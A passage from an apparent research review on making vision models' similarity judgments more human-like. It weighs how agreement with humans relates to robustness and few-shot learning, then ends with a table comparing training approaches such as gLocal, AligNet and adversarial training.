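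Across all 491 models, with ImageNet accuracy held constant, distance from the average level of agreement explained only about 2% to 6% of the remaining variation in accuracy on the three shifted test sets. By comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone had correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 with accuracy on those sets. Distance from average agreement explained more in few-shot learning, at about 20% of the variation in one-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100. The link with agreement was weaker for pictures of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs that people had judged.

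The theory fits the data less closely than the shared U shape suggests. In the theory, the lowest point is where agreement is no better than chance, but in the statistical test it was at the average of the 491 models. Under the theory, a model would also have to reverse human similarities systematically to benefit from agreement below chance. A simpler explanation for successful models with low agreement is that they contain useful information but weight it differently from people, as CLIP does before re-weighting.

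Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that raising a model's agreement with humans only to a medium level can damage its performance, and that developers without enough human data may do better to avoid alignment. A comparison of different models does not establish this, and the training experiments provide some evidence against it. Students of AligNet's unaligned teacher reached only intermediate agreement on THINGS, but did almost as well at one-shot classification as the more human-like students.

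High agreement with human judgments does not guarantee better generalization either. The unconstrained transformation that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested in 2023 raised CLIP's agreement as much as gLocal did but badly hurt few-shot learning. In both cases, what the training preserved or added mattered more than the agreement score.

The study also uses "adversarial robustness" to mean accuracy on ImageNet-A, so no attack tests support its conclusion that human-like models are less susceptible to adversarial attacks.

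### Benefits and costs of each route

More varied pretraining data has the best record of improving accuracy on new kinds of photographs. Adversarial training is the only route with strong evidence that it protects against attacks, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images by several points. Direct alignment gives the largest gains in agreement with humans on the kind of judgment it trains, but its effect on accuracy depends on the method. AligNet slightly improved accuracy, whereas fine-tuning on NIGHTS usually made classification worse in tests by Sundaram and colleagues.

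The last table combines results from different models and tests, so its cells show the direction and rough size of each effect rather than a ranking. "No evidence" means none of the studies discussed here tested that combination.

| Route | Human agreement | Few-shot learning | Shift robustness | Attack robustness | Clean accuracy | Human data | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data and larger models | Better at recognising objects; levels off on similarity | Usually better | Large gains, mainly from data | Inconsistent | Higher with more data | Labels or captions, no similarity judgments | Very high |
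| Adversarial training | More human-like response to small changes; category boundaries still differ | No evidence | Better on drawings, usually worse on difficult or damaged photographs | Strong within the trained limit | 2 to 11 points lower | Ordinary labels | About four times ordinary training |
| gLocal | CLIP rises to about 60% on THINGS | Up 1 to 2 points for CLIP; mostly worse for ImageNet models | Better on unfamiliar subcategories for CLIP | No evidence | Unchanged if the old classifier is kept | 4.7 million choices about 1,854 images | Very low: one matrix |
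| AligNet | Average rises from 42% to 61% on THINGS | Usually better, mostly because of the teacher | Better on subcategories and difficult photographs; little gain for the strongest model | No evidence | Slightly higher on average | Same choices as gLocal | Moderate, plus a large pretrained teacher |
| Fine-tuning on NIGHTS | Rises to about 94–96% on NIGHTS | Better when retrieving examples for image-text models | No clear evidence | Almost none | Usually lower | About 20,000 triplets | Low: under 1% of weights |
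| Neural harmonizer | Large rise in agreement on important regions | No evidence | No evidence | Some, under a weak attack | Equal or higher, cause uncertain | Maps for about 196,000 images | High: trains the whole network and its gradients |
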